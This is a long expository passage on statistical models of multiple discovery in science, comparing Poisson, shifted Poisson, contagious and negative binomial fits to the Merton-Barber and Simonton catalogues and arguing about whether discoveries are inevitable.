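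We can test the method on the Prussian cavalry figures, because we know the full counts. Suppose we had only the 26 corps-years with two or more deaths. Their mean is 2.19, which gives a μ of 0.53, whereas the true average is 0.61. We would then estimate 82 corps-years with one death and 155 with none, but the real numbers are 65 and 109. The method gets the order of magnitude right but overestimates the number of corps-years without deaths by more than 40 per cent, even though these data follow a Poisson distribution about as closely as real data do. An error of this size is unremarkable with only 26 cases.

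The catalogues are longer, so sampling error matters less for them. The choice of which cases to fit matters more.

| Cases used for the fit | μ | Made by nobody | Singletons | Share made by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merton and Barber, all | 1.40 | 160 | 224 | 25% |
| Merton and Barber, 2 to 4 discoverers | 0.97 | 370 | 361 | 38% |
| Simonton, all | 0.76 | 1,515 | 1,156 | 47% |
| Simonton, 2 to 4 discoverers | 0.69 | 1,863 | 1,294 | 50% |

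Leaving out 17 of Merton and Barber's cases more than doubles the estimated number of discoveries that nobody made. This is odd, since nonuplets should be very weak evidence about discoveries that everybody missed. They affect the estimate only because the model uses a single μ for both ends of the distribution. If no single μ governs both ends, the fit to the bulk of the list is probably the better guide to the neighbouring classes, but we would then be extrapolating from a model that we know fails at the high end.

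The estimated number of singletons also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Extrapolated to a multiplicity of one, the power law that fits Merton and Barber's list well implies about 2,200 singletons, roughly ten times as many as the Poisson distribution with a μ of 1.40. It gives no estimate for a multiplicity of zero, because zero raised to a negative power is infinite. Ecologists have the same problem when they try to estimate how many species their traps have missed. *Fitting and Graphing Discrete Distributions* describes a collection of butterflies from Malaya in which 118 species appeared once and 74 appeared twice, and notes that answering questions about an unseen class requires either more information or a theory.

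In a 1986 paper, Simonton concluded from his theory that more than a third of potential discoveries are never made, and that multiples are less common than either singletons or these failures. The share that nobody makes exceeds one third only if μ is below 1.10, and multiples are rarer than singletons only if μ is below 1.26. Price's value meets both conditions, and so does every fit in the table except the one that uses all of Merton and Barber's cases. With a μ of 1.40, the order reverses, with multiples at 41 per cent, singletons at 35 per cent and discoveries that nobody made at 25 per cent.

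In another paper from 1986, Simonton built six computer models of multiple discovery that all started from the same random mechanism. He then added complications such as exhaustion, news of other people's successes and failures, and differences in the probability of success. The models produced the same distribution of multiplicities but different numbers of potential discoveries that nobody makes. This suggests that a longer catalogue of multiples would narrow the estimate of μ without showing which model to use it in.

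## From the fitted mean to the case against inevitability

When Simonton first fitted the Poisson distribution to lists of multiples in 1978, he was more interested in what it implied about progress than in the curve itself. He argued that if searchers succeed as the formula describes, luck plays so large a part that neither the state of society nor a great mind can guarantee a discovery.

The catalogues give values of the fitted mean, μ, between about 0.7 and 1.4, so Price's round figure of 1 is close enough for this argument. With 1,000 searchers, a mean of 1 gives each of them one chance in 1,000 of making any particular discovery, and 37 per cent of potential discoveries remain unmade. A potential discovery picked out at the start of the period therefore has only a 63 per cent chance of being made by the end.

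In *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton similarly concludes that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", and that the advance of science and technology is therefore largely indeterminate. Forty years later, Simonton (2018) wrote more bluntly in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* that the Poisson fit throws any deterministic explanation "immediately into the trashcan". He reasoned that a deterministic process should produce many more large multiples than small ones, whereas doublets outnumber all the larger multiples together.

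### What near-certainty would look like

We can check this reasoning by working out what a catalogue would contain if discovery were close to certain. μ would have to be about 4.6 for 99 per cent of potential discoveries to be made, and about 2.3 for 90 per cent. The next table scales the expected counts to 264 multiples, the length of Merton and Barber's list.

| Multiplicity | Merton and Barber | μ = 1 (37% unmade) | μ = 2.3 (10% unmade) | μ = 4.6 (1% unmade) |
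|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 183.8 | 104.5 | 29.7 |
| 3 | 51 | 61.3 | 80.2 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 15.3 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.1 | 21.3 | 48.3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 | 11.9 | 88.1 |

With a μ of 4.6, quadruplets would outnumber doublets by almost 1.8 to one, a third of all multiples would have six or more discoverers, and the average multiple would have 4.8. Singletons, which most people regard as the normal kind of discovery, would make up less than 5 per cent of the discoveries made. Neither list fits this pattern. Merton and Barber's has more than ten doublets for every quadruplet, and Simonton's has 25.

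Simonton's claim about large and small multiples needs one correction. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, so doublets remain the most common multiples until μ reaches 3, at which point 95 per cent of potential discoveries are made at least once. If nine out of ten potential discoveries were bound to be made, there would still be more doublets than triplets. Merton and Barber's counts are evidence against this level of inevitability because they fall more steeply, with 179 doublets and 51 triplets where we would expect 104 and 80.

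Under the simple model, then, the catalogues rule out near-certain discovery. Merton could reply that publication keeps large multiples from reaching their full size, so any estimate of μ from the counts would be too low. Unlike Simonton, Li and colleagues regard multiples as support for Merton's view that discoveries arise from their historical context, even though they reject the Poisson distribution.

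### Luck and the great genius

Simonton used the same figures to argue against the genius explanation, which he called "no more tenable" than social determinism. If a great scientist could be relied on to make a discovery, that scientist's p would be close to 1, but the Poisson distribution requires every searcher's p to be small.

Scientists can still differ in how many discoveries they make. Simonton uses Lotka's law, a rule of thumb that the number of people with k successes is proportional to 1/k². For every 100 creators with one success, there are 25 with two and one with ten. In his account, the person with ten has mostly made more attempts, and prolific scientists take part in more multiples because they have more discoveries that somebody else might duplicate. Even someone who makes ten of 1,000 possible discoveries has a p of only 0.01 for each, which is small enough for the Poisson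 formula.

But the fit is not good evidence that every p is small. Suppose that each potential discovery has one outstanding scientist with an even chance of making it, and that everyone else's small chances add up to 0.5. Scaled to the 449 doublets in Simonton's list, this model gives 105 triplets and 17 quadruplets, while the list has 104 and 18. We couldn't use the list to distinguish this model from a pure Poisson one, even though the leading scientist in the field makes half of all potential discoveries.

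The model can also be used to estimate how many of a great scientist's discoveries other people would have made, which the dispute over genius usually leaves vague. If the searchers are independent and the great scientist's own p is small, the chance that nobody else makes a given discovery in the same period is about e^(−μ). With a μ of 1, others would have missed 37 per cent of that scientist's discoveries and made the other 63 per cent. Over the range of fitted values, the share missed runs from a quarter to a half.

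By 2018 Simonton was giving more weight to individual scientists, writing that physics would look very different if Copernicus, Galileo, Descartes, Newton or Einstein had died in infancy. His own model only partly supports this. Going without a third of Newton's discoveries for a generation would be a serious loss, but the model gives no reason to think that later physicists would not have made them. It also treats all discoveries as interchangeable, so we cannot use it to determine whether the missing third would have included the law of gravitation or a minor result in optics.

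### The simulations of 1986

Simonton's six computer models from 1986 were Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to decide who succeeds and count the results over many runs. The models produced matching distributions of multiplicities whatever complications he added, but different numbers of potential discoveries that nobody makes. In another paper that year, he concluded more generally that the mechanism behind multiples is "stochastic rather than deterministic", meaning that it works by chance.

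The agreement among the models supports that conclusion, since the Poisson pattern still appears when the models are made considerably more realistic. But where the models disagree, they pose a problem for the 1978 argument, which infers the number of failures from the multiplicities.

Price's tree shows how the number of failures can change while the multiplicities do not. Adding 1,000 apples that hang too high for anybody to touch would not change which apples the pickers grasp or how many hands are on each, so a catalogue of multiples would stay the same. But the number of untouched apples would rise from 368 to 1,368, and their share from 37 to 68 per cent.

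Simonton also used thought experiments to examine another part of the zeitgeist view, that potential discoveries are causally linked. The electric railway, for instance, could not come before the electric motor. Such links can fix the order of discoveries without making any of them due in a particular year. Suppose each of five discoveries becomes possible only in the period after the previous one is made, and then has a 63 per cent chance of being made in each period. The chance that all five are made in five periods, the fewest possible, is 10 per cent, and on average they take about eight.

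### In this period, or sooner or later

"Inevitable" can mean that somebody will make a discovery within a given period, or that somebody will make it eventually. Simonton's calculation concerns a single period. To see what happens over several, let the 1,000 blindfolded pickers try again. After each round they remove every apple that anyone has grasped and announce the result, and in the next round each picker again has one chance in 1,000 of grasping any particular apple that remains. (A picker may now grasp several apples in a round, or none.)

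| Round | Apples at the start | Doublets | Triplets | Quadruplets | Apples still untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 184 | 61 | 15 | 368 |
| 2 | 368 | 68 | 23 | 6 | 135 |
| 3 | 135 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| All five | 1,000 | 289 | 96 | 24 | 7 |

After five rounds the pickers have grasped more than 99 per cent of the apples. But the catalogue for all five rounds has the same proportions as the catalogue for the first round, with three doublets for every triplet and four triplets for every quadruplet. A historian who fitted a Poisson distribution to it would again get a μ of 1 and might conclude that 37 per cent of the apples were still on the tree, when only seven apples are.

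This is a serious gap in the argument. The μ we estimate from a catalogue is a mean per round, where a round lasts as long as searchers remain unaware of one another's success. Merton and Barber's list covers about 350 years, which may include many rounds. We cannot learn from the catalogue how many times people went back to discoveries everybody had missed.

If the mean per period stays at μ, the probability that a discovery has still not been made after t periods is e^(−μt). For any μ above zero, this becomes very small once t is large enough. The same is true of deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry. More than half of the corps-years had no such deaths, so a death in a given corps and year was far from inevitable. Over 20 years, however, the expected number of deaths per corps was 12.2, and the chance that a corps would have none was about one in 200,000.

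Eventual discovery can still take a long time. If 100 people are looking for something and each has one chance in 10,000 of finding it in any year, the chance that it remains unfound is 37 per cent after a century and falls to 1 per cent only after 460 years. People must also keep searching. Suppose that interest fades, so that μ starts at 1 and halves in every period. The sum of μ over all periods then never exceeds 2, and about 14 per cent of the potential discoveries are never made. A small chance per period can therefore lead to near-certainty in the long run, but does not ensure it.

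Simonton's argument applies to Kroeber's claim that Mendelian genetics had to come in 1900. The dates in the catalogues also count against the claim. Simonton cites an inquiry in which only a fifth of multiples had all their discoveries within a single year, while more than a third were spread over a decade or longer. Mendel's lead of about 35 years is hard to explain by supposing that his part of Europe was more advanced than that of his rediscoverers, because one of them, Tschermak, was also Austrian, and Tschermak's maternal grandfather had taught Mendel botany at the University of Vienna.

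The looser claim doesn't specify a date, so no delay can refute it. In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Pievani attributes it to a sceptic about serendipity, who insists that when the time was ripe "someone would have got there sooner or later". Pievani objects that we cannot rerun history to check, and that hindsight makes a run of coincidences look like destiny. One of his examples is the chemist Édouard Benedictus, who dropped a flask in the early 1900s and noticed that a film of dried collodion held the broken glass together. Benedictus put his shatterproof glass in a cupboard and returned to it only when the growth of the car market had created a use for it. By then other people would have had a reason to look for such a glass, and one of them would plausibly have found it soon. But that search did not take place, so we can only guess at its n and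 p.

Philosophers of science also discuss a kind of inevitability unrelated to timing, the claim that any successful investigation of a subject must arrive at basically the same results. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) separates this from the claim that correct results will come with enough time and resources, and argues that multiples do not settle whether successful investigations must agree. Researchers who never communicate may still have learned the same theories and methods, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people with a different starting point would have found. The value of μ is irrelevant to that dispute, because the model describes how many people arrive at a result and assumes that the result was there to find.

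### Whose chance is small

Simonton infers from a small p that a discovery is uncertain, but p is one searcher's probability of success, and the zeitgeist explanation is about the whole community. The probability that at least one of n searchers succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000 for each searcher, this is 63 per cent for 1,000 searchers, 95 per cent for 3,000 and 99 per cent for 4,600. Merton had made inevitability depend on the attention of "an appreciable number of investigators", so he could accept a small p.

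The cavalry, which Simonton uses as his example of a Poisson process, also illustrates this. Any one soldier was very unlikely to die from a horse kick, but the ten corps together averaged about six such deaths a year, and the chance of a year with none was about 0.2 per cent. Simonton is mistaken when he writes that the Poisson distribution suits events so improbable that their co-occurrence must be extremely rare. Of the 91 corps-years in which anybody died, 26 had more than one death. The distribution requires each individual's chance to be small, but it does not limit μ.

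So the case against inevitability has to rest on μ, and the smallness of p adds nothing to it. The catalogues hardly constrain p anyway. Any large n fits as well as any other if p shrinks to match, and even small values of n are hard to exclude. If ten searchers each had an 8 per cent chance of success, we would expect 104 triplets and 16 quadruplets alongside Simonton's 449 doublets, again very close to his 104 and 18. To learn whether p is 8 per cent or a hundredth of that, we would need to know how many people were looking, and Merton complained that the record lacks this information.

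The comparison with a μ of 4.6 also fails when there are very few searchers. Two teams that each have a 90 per cent chance will together make 99 per cent of the discoveries they pursue, but they cannot produce anything larger than a doublet. A defender of the zeitgeist could argue that most ripe problems attract one or two capable teams and a few attract more, so the steep fall from doublets to larger multiples in the catalogues reflects the number of teams and has little to do with luck.

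Price's apple tree can be read as a version of this defence, though Price may not have intended it. All 1,000 people get an apple, and the one chance in 1,000 is the chance of grasping a particular apple. In research terms, this could mean that each of 1,000 teams chooses one of 1,000 problems at random and always solves it. This gives the same counts that Price compared with Merton's list. Every problem that receives attention yields a discovery, as Merton said it would, and the other 368 remain unsolved because no team chose them.

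This is probably the best reply available to Merton's side, but it leaves the spread of attention unexplained. If the social needs and scientific developments that Merton emphasised strongly influenced what people work on, teams would crowd onto the ripest problems, and large multiples would be much more common than if teams chose at random. The 11 cases with six or more discoverers in Merton and Barber's list may reflect such crowding. But for the great majority of multiples, a defender who treats discovery as certain wherever there is attention must explain why attention is spread almost as if at random.

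### Chance as the primary cause

*Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004) treats chance as first among equals, with logic, genius and the zeitgeist enhancing or constraining it. In Simonton's account, chance operates when scientists combine ideas without knowing beforehand which combinations will work. He said this does not reduce creative scientists to lucky ones, because some people are lucky so consistently that genius probably includes an ability to exploit chance.

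In his 2018 account, the zeitgeist, or state of knowledge, matters at the beginning, when it supplies ideas, and at the end, when other scientists decide which results to accept. Each scientist learns only a sample of what the field knows, from particular teachers, books and colleagues, often adds ideas from outside, and then tries out combinations. In the Poisson model, the state of knowledge affects how many people search and how likely each is to succeed, which together make up μ.

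If the state of a science sets μ, then a science can reach a state in which μ is 4.6 for some discovery, and somebody is almost sure to make it. This leaves more room for Merton's view than Simonton suggests when he describes determinism as "dead and buried", although his evidence indicates that μ has usually been much lower.

The account also gives a reason for the low values. People who start from different samples of ideas will seldom reach the same combination, and Simonton thinks exact duplicates are so unlikely that many supposed multiples are really different discoveries under one name. Measure for Measure emphasises instead that researchers in a field share so much background knowledge that we should not be surprised when they reach the same result. How far the samples overlap is an empirical question, and the answer affects the shape of the distribution as well as the size of μ.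 Researchers who share most of their ideas will tend to succeed together when those ideas are sufficient and fail together when they are not, which produces more large multiples and more complete failures than independent researchers with the same average success would produce.

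## When news of a discovery stops the other searchers

Merton's idea that singletons are forestalled multiples depends on news of a discovery reaching the other searchers, which never happens to Price's apple pickers. The communication lag is the time between a first discovery and the other searchers learning of it. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) describes its effects as a common experience in science. When an interesting idea begins to circulate, there is a good chance that somebody has already proposed it without attracting much attention, or that somebody else will propose it again if the news travels too slowly.

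In 1983 two sociologists, Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner, put the effect of such news into a mathematical model.

### Brannigan and Wanner's model

They published two papers that year, *Historical distributions of multiple discoveries and theories of scientific change* and *Multiple discoveries in science: A test of the communication theory*. They had obtained a copy of Simonton's list of multiples and wanted to know whether nationality, discipline and specialisation affected the number of discoverers and the spread of their dates, and whether these patterns had changed over the centuries. They doubted from the start that chance encounters between scientists and discoveries could fully explain multiple discoveries.

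Their alternative was a "negative contagious" Poisson model. In an ordinary Poisson process, discoveries arrive at a constant average rate, however many people have already succeeded. In a contagious one, each success changes the rate. The standard version starts at a rate α and adds β for every discoverer so far, so that after k discoveries the rate is

α + βk

When β is positive, each discovery makes another more likely, as with cases of a contagious disease. When β is negative, each discovery makes another less likely, as we would expect if news of it persuades rivals to stop. Over one period, the mean number of discoverers is α(e^β − 1)/β. The variance is e^β times the mean, so the spread is smaller than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean when β is negative and larger when β is positive.

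Suppose that α is 1 and β is −0.2. The rate falls from 1 to 0.8 after one discovery, to 0.6 after two, and to zero after five. For 1,000 potential discoveries we would expect 180 doublets, 40 triplets and 4 quadruplets, whereas Price's tree gives 184, 61 and 15. The number of doublets hardly changes, but about a third of the triplets and most of the quadruplets disappear.

Brannigan and Wanner argued that a model of this kind explains the catalogues better than the simple Poisson does, and that it fits a zeitgeist theory in which communication is the main factor. As in Merton's account, a ripe discovery can have few recorded discoverers because the other searchers heard the news and stopped. On their theory, multiples should have fewer discoverers and closer dates as communication improves, and they reported a change in the distribution over time that they took as support.

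The argument from history is hard to assess because the number of scientists grew over the same centuries. If the lag falls by half while the number of rivals doubles, the expected number of duplicate discoveries stays the same. A fall in multiplicity could mean that communication improved faster than competition grew, or that each searcher's chance of success declined, perhaps because people had specialised. It could also reflect how compilers treated recent cases. A change in the dates is better evidence about news than a change in the number of discoverers, but someone who favours a chance model can also accept that news has sped up.

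### Simonton's reply

Simonton (1986) replied in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* that the simple Poisson distribution is the limit of the contagious one as β approaches zero. The mean and variance in the data are so nearly equal that β must be close to zero, which makes the two models' predictions virtually the same. He added that both models imply that more than a third of potential discoveries are never made, and that the small contagion effect in all three catalogues is positive, whereas a communication theory predicts a negative one.

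The contagious Poisson has two adjustable parameters, so it will always fit at least as well as the ordinary Poisson, its special case with one. A slightly better fit is therefore no reason to prefer it. Under a contagious Poisson, the ratios between neighbouring classes rise or fall steadily, depending on the sign of β, but in Simonton's list they are level at 0.69 for triplets and quadruplets. There is no sign of the fall that negative contagion would produce, although with only 18 quadruplets we could easily miss a gentle one.

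A negative β would not have established that communication was at work either. A model of ten searchers, each with an 8 per cent chance of success, also fits the bulk of Simonton's list, even if none of them ever hears from the others. Each success leaves one fewer person searching, so the rate of discovery falls by a tenth of its starting value. This is exactly a negative contagious Poisson, with α at 0.83 and β at −0.083. Because β measures only how much the rate changes after a success, it cannot distinguish the effect of news from that of a small pool of searchers.

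The point about failures is the cleverest of the four, because it uses Brannigan and Wanner's model to undermine the theory they wanted it to support. Contagion can begin only after somebody has succeeded, so the probability that nobody succeeds is e^(−α), whatever the value of β. If α is near the values of μ that fit the catalogues, a third or more of the potential discoveries remain unmade, and adding negative contagion does not bring discovery any closer to inevitable. Near-certainty would require an α of about 4.6, but if the rate declines in a straight line, an α that large does not come close to fitting the observed counts.

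Simonton also allowed for the effect of communication. In another 1986 paper, on stochastic models of multiple discovery, he himself used a contagious Poisson model to represent a restriction on communication that makes duplicate discoveries fall close together in time. This is still a chance model, even though each discovery changes the probability of another.

This is a good answer to Brannigan and Wanner's model, but a weaker answer to the theory behind it. The straight-line rule ties the chance of a first discovery to the rate of later ones, and a defender of the zeitgeist theory has no reason to accept that link. In Merton's account, the important change comes once, when the first discoverer publishes and nearly all the others stop. News of a fourth discovery should hardly matter, so we need a model that treats the first discoverer separately.

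### One certain discoverer and a Poisson number of others

We assume that somebody is certain to make the discovery eventually, and measure time from that moment. At that point r rivals are still at work, each finishing at a constant average rate of λ per year. The news reaches them L years later, and they all stop.

Each short slice of the lag brings a tiny, independent chance that one of the rivals finishes. As in Regan's model of rival proofs, the number of further discoverers therefore follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean is

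ν = rλL

The total multiplicity is one more than this number, since the first discoverer counts too. The probability of exactly k discoverers is therefore

P(k) = ν^(k−1) e^(−ν)/(k − 1)!

for k of 1 or more, and P(0) is zero. This is a shifted Poisson distribution. The derivation assumes that there are enough rivals for the rate to stay about the same when one or two of them finish.

If there are 20 rivals, each with about a 5 per cent chance of finishing in any year, and news of a discovery takes six months to reach them, ν is 0.5. We expect 61 per cent of discoveries to be singletons, 30 per cent doublets and 8 per cent triplets. Doubling either the number of rivals or the lag raises ν to 1 and reduces the share of singletons to 37 per cent. Every singleton is a forestalled multiple in Merton's sense, because 20 or 40 other people would have finished if the news had not stopped them.

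We again fit the model by matching the mean of the truncated list. Simonton's 579 multiples average 2.288 discoverers, or 1.288 besides the first. A Poisson variable restricted to values of at least 1 has a mean of ν/(1 − e^(−ν)), which equals 1.288 when ν is 0.53. The next table compares this fit with the ordinary Poisson fit, in which μ is 0.76.

| Multiplicity | Simonton's list | Ordinary Poisson | Shifted Poisson |
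|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 441.5 | 439.0 |
| 3 | 104 | 112.4 | 116.4 |
| 4 | 18 | 21.4 | 20.6 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The expected counts from the two distributions never differ by more than four cases. They are close because the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3 in the ordinary distribution and ν/2 in the shifted one, so a ν two thirds the size of μ gives the same ratio. The ratios of quadruplets to triplets, μ/4 and ν/3, then differ by only a ninth.

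The ordinary Poisson fits Simonton's list slightly better than the shifted Poisson. The list is about five times as probable under it, and chi-squared is 6.2 against 10.0. But this advantage comes entirely from the eight largest cases, which neither model fits well. When fitted only to the cases with two to four discoverers, the shifted Poisson predicts 447.8, 106.4 and 16.8 cases, and the list has 449, 104 and 18. If one of the two models were exactly right, we would need roughly 10,000 multiples to tell which with reasonable confidence. Merton and Barber's list doesn't help, because both models predict too few large cases there. The shifted Poisson predicts fewer than two cases with six or more discoverers, and the list has 11.

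The two models differ on the missing classes. The ordinary Poisson implies that nobody made 47 per cent of the potential discoveries, while the shifted Poisson implies that somebody made every one.

### Lags of different lengths

The model also fits the dates of discoveries poorly. If the rivals finish at a constant rate until the news arrives, the second discovery in a doublet is equally likely to come at any moment during the lag. In the inquiry that Simonton cites, a fifth of multiples fell within one year, so the lag should be about five years and no doublet should be spread over a longer period. But more than a third of those multiples were spread over a decade or longer.

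The lag varies from one discovery to another. Four groups of mathematicians announced the same knot polynomial within days, but Mendel's paper had little influence on research into heredity for some 35 years.

A simple model with a varying lag gives news that has not yet arrived the same chance of arriving each month. After the first discovery, a rival finishes before the news arrives with probability q. If one does, the probability that another rival finishes before the news arrives is again q. Each class is therefore q times the size of the one before it, and the formula has no factorials.

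For Simonton's list, q is 0.224. The expected counts are 449.4 doublets (449 observed), 100.6 triplets (104), 22.5 quadruplets (18) and 6.5 larger multiples (8). Chi-squared is 1.4, and chance alone would produce a misfit at least this large in about half of all lists. A model in which every discovery is certain to be made therefore fits Simonton's list better than the Poisson distribution he used to argue against that certainty.

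The same rule with q at 0.37 appeared earlier as a curve with no theory behind it, and it explained 98 per cent of the variance in Merton and Barber's list. It now has a theory, but it still fails a chi-squared test against the list (12.5 on three degrees of freedom). This is a large improvement on 51.7, but the list has more than twice as many cases with six or more discoverers as the rule predicts. Real lags between discoveries must also vary even more than this version allows, because if a fifth of doublets fall within a year, it puts only about 11 per cent of them a decade or more apart.

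Varying lags also weaken Simonton's point about the sign of the contagion. A positive contagious Poisson whose rate begins at 0.25 and rises by 0.25 with every success gives exactly the same proportions of doublets, triplets and larger multiples as varying lags do. Its contagion is stronger than the modest effect Simonton estimated, but in the same direction. Someone who fitted a contagious Poisson to a list of multiples produced by rivals who stop when they hear the news could therefore conclude that discoveries encourage one another. The communication theory predicts a drop after the first discovery, between singletons and doublets, but the catalogues can't show it because they begin at doublets.

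### Why truncated counts cannot decide

Simonton's computer simulations had already produced matching distributions of multiplicities even though the numbers of failures differed. The reason is quite general and has a short proof.

Let Q(k) be the proportion of all multiples that have k discoverers, for k of 2 or more. Now choose any share a for the potential discoveries that nobody makes and any share b for the singletons, as long as a and b add up to less than 1. Define

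P(0) = a, P(1) = b, and P(k) = (1 − a − b) × Q(k) for k of 2 or more.

This is a valid distribution, and the proportion of its multiples with k discoverers is Q(k), whatever a and b are. A catalogue of multiples is therefore a sample from Q alone, and the probability of obtaining any particular catalogue of a given length is the same whether a is 0, 0.47 or 0.9. A longer catalogue gives a more precise estimate of Q but no information about a.

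A formula avoids this problem only by assuming a relation between the classes we can count and those we cannot, as the Poisson ratio rule does. The next table shows what five assumptions imply for Simonton's 579 cases.

| Model | Chi-squared | Singletons | Made by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Poisson, one period of search | 6.2 | 1,156 | 1,515 (47%) |
| Ordinary Poisson, search repeated until someone succeeds | 6.2 | 1,156 | 0 |
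| Shifted Poisson, fixed lag | 10.0 | 828 | 0 |
| News arriving at a constant rate | 1.4 | 2,007 | 0 |
| Positive contagion, one period of search | 1.4 | 2,007 | 8,967 (78%) |

Models with the same chi-squared predict exactly the same distribution of multiples, so no list of multiples, however long, could distinguish them. The first such pair is Price's pickers after a single round and after enough rounds to clear the tree. In the second pair, the share of potential discoveries that nobody makes is zero in one model and 78 per cent in the other.

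Simplicity doesn't favor any model in the table either, since each has one adjustable number. The ordinary Poisson's assumptions are natural for Price's blindfolded crowd, but for scientists who read journals and return to unsolved problems, they are not obviously more natural than those of the shifted version.

The result is as much a problem for Merton as for Simonton. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling the idea that singletons need a special explanation an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", and he was right that the catalogues cannot refute it. The counts fit equally well whether every discovery was inevitable or most potential discoveries were missed, so they give a historian no reason to abandon either view.

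### Evidence that could decide

Li and colleagues collected multiples on a large scale by looking for papers that independently displaced the same older reference, meaning that later authors cited them instead. With the help of a language model, they identified 624 multiples from 1900 to 2020. Larger collections could establish the shape of the tail, but by the argument above, we cannot use them to work out how many discoveries nobody made.

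Counting singletons would narrow the choice of model further. For every 579 multiples, the models in the table imply 828, 1,156 or 2,007 singletons, and a fairly rough census could distinguish between figures that far apart. But it would not separate the twins, which imply the same number of singletons as well.

The Protein Data Bank, whose records include the singletons, illustrates the difficulty. With an ordinary Poisson distribution, the 2.9 per cent duplication rate that Clancy reports would imply that 94 per cent of the structures solvable in the period went unsolved. With a shifted Poisson, the same rate gives a ν of about 0.03, and every structure is eventually solved. The 880 multiples that Li and colleagues took from the same source would not show which model is right, because we would expect about 17 triplets among them with the ordinary Poisson and 13 with the shifted one.

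The missing evidence is about failure. To collect it, somebody would have to list a set of open problems in advance and follow all of them, including those that nobody solves, recording who worked on each problem and when they gave up. Data on successes cannot replace this information, however they are analysed.

The two readings would differ little at the start of such a study. If ν is 0.53 and people search at the same rate before the first discovery as they do during the lag, 59 per cent of the problems would still be open after one communication lag, 35 per cent after two, about 7 per cent after five, and less than 1 per cent after nine. Discovery is "certain" in the shifted model, but it can still take a long time, and luck can still play a large part in who makes it and when. If the share of open problems kept falling in this way, the defenders of inevitability would be right about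 eventual discovery. If it levelled off at 30 or 40 per cent because people lost interest, many possible discoveries would never be made, as Simonton supposed.

Cases in which news was held back would provide a different kind of evidence. Cavendish's unpublished work is one, and wartime secrecy must have created others. If ν is proportional to the lag, doubling the lag should double the average number of further discoverers while the number of rivals stays the same. A historian who found enough such cases could learn how many rivals an announcement normally stops, and then estimate how many singletons were forestalled multiples. The estimate would still leave out discoveries that were never announced because nobody had succeeded in making them.

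Even a well-run study of open problems would be biased in favour of the zeitgeist, because people list problems that they already understand and care about, and those problems attract searchers. Nobody in 1890 could have listed X-rays as something to look for. We have no list to follow for discoveries that nobody can describe beforehand, and the share of them that goes unmade may be much higher than for well-known problems.

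## Discoveries that are not equally easy to find

On Price's tree every apple is equally easy to reach, but real discoveries surely differ. Anyone with a telescope could find sunspots, and at least four people did around 1611. Far fewer people could have found Mendel's laws, which took years of breeding and counting peas. In terms of the model, μ varies from one potential discovery to another.

Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 apples are hard to reach and have a μ of 0.8, while the other 50 are easy to reach and have a μ of 4.8. The average μ is still 1, so we still expect 1,000 hands in total.

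| Hands on an apple | All apples alike (μ = 1) | 950 hard apples (μ = 0.8) | 50 easy apples (μ = 4.8) | Hard and easy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 367.9 | 426.9 | 0.4 | 427.3 |
| 1 | 367.9 | 341.5 | 2.0 | 343.5 |
| 2 | 183.9 | 136.6 | 4.7 | 141.3 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 36.4 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 0.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 |

The expected number of apples with six or more hands rises from less than one to nearly 18, and almost all of them are easy apples. The number of untouched apples also rises, from 368 to 427, because so many hands reach for the easy ones. The middle of the distribution shrinks, with 23 per cent fewer doublets.

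The variance of the counts equals the average of μ plus the variance of μ. Here that is 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, compared with 1 for a Poisson distribution with the same average. The pickers are still blindfolded and independent of one another.

### The negative binomial distribution

Two levels of difficulty are enough for an illustration, but difficulty probably varies continuously. The statisticians Major Greenwood and Udny Yule solved a problem of the same form in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920), a paper on repeated accidents and attacks of disease. As Bensman (2005) explains in *Urquhart's Law*, they had data on accidents among women working in British munitions factories during the First World War. They assumed that each worker had her own mean accident rate and that these rates followed a gamma distribution, a skewed curve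 in which most workers have low rates and a few have high ones. The model fitted the data very well.

For discoveries, μ takes the place of a worker's accident rate. The gamma distribution has a shape r and a scale θ, and its density is

f(μ) = μ^(r−1) e^(−μ/θ) / [Γ(r) θ^r]

where Γ(r) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average μ is rθ. A small r means that potential discoveries differ greatly in difficulty, and a very large r means that they are nearly all alike. To find the probability of k discoverers, we average the Poisson formula over all values of μ:

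P(k) = ∫ [μ^k e^(−μ)/k!] f(μ) dμ

Collecting the terms that contain μ gives μ^(k+r−1) e^(−μ(1+θ)/θ), which again has the form of a gamma density, so its integral is Γ(k + r) × [θ/(1 + θ)]^(k+r). Writing q for θ/(1 + θ), we get

P(k) = [Γ(k + r)/(k! Γ(r))] × (1 − q)^r × q^k

This is the negative binomial distribution. If r and θ are both 1, the average μ is 1 and P(k) = 1/2^(k+1). On a tree of 1,000 apples, 500 would then have no hands on them, 250 would have one, 125 would have two, 62 or 63 would have three, and about 16 would have six or more.

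The check on neighbouring classes, k × P(k)/P(k − 1), gives q(k − 1 + r), so it rises by q at every step, whereas for a Poisson distribution it stays constant. In Merton and Barber's list it goes from 0.85 to 1.33 to 1.76, rising by nearly 0.5 each time.

Library loans, Bensman's own subject, show how badly a Poisson distribution can fit when items differ in appeal. In 1956 the Science Museum Library in London lent scientific journals to outside organisations 53,216 times. It held roughly 18,000 titles, so the average was about three loans per title. A Poisson distribution with that mean predicts that 936 titles would have had no loans. About 12,400 had none, although this figure depends on a rough estimate of the library's holdings. A negative binomial distribution fits much better, though not exactly.

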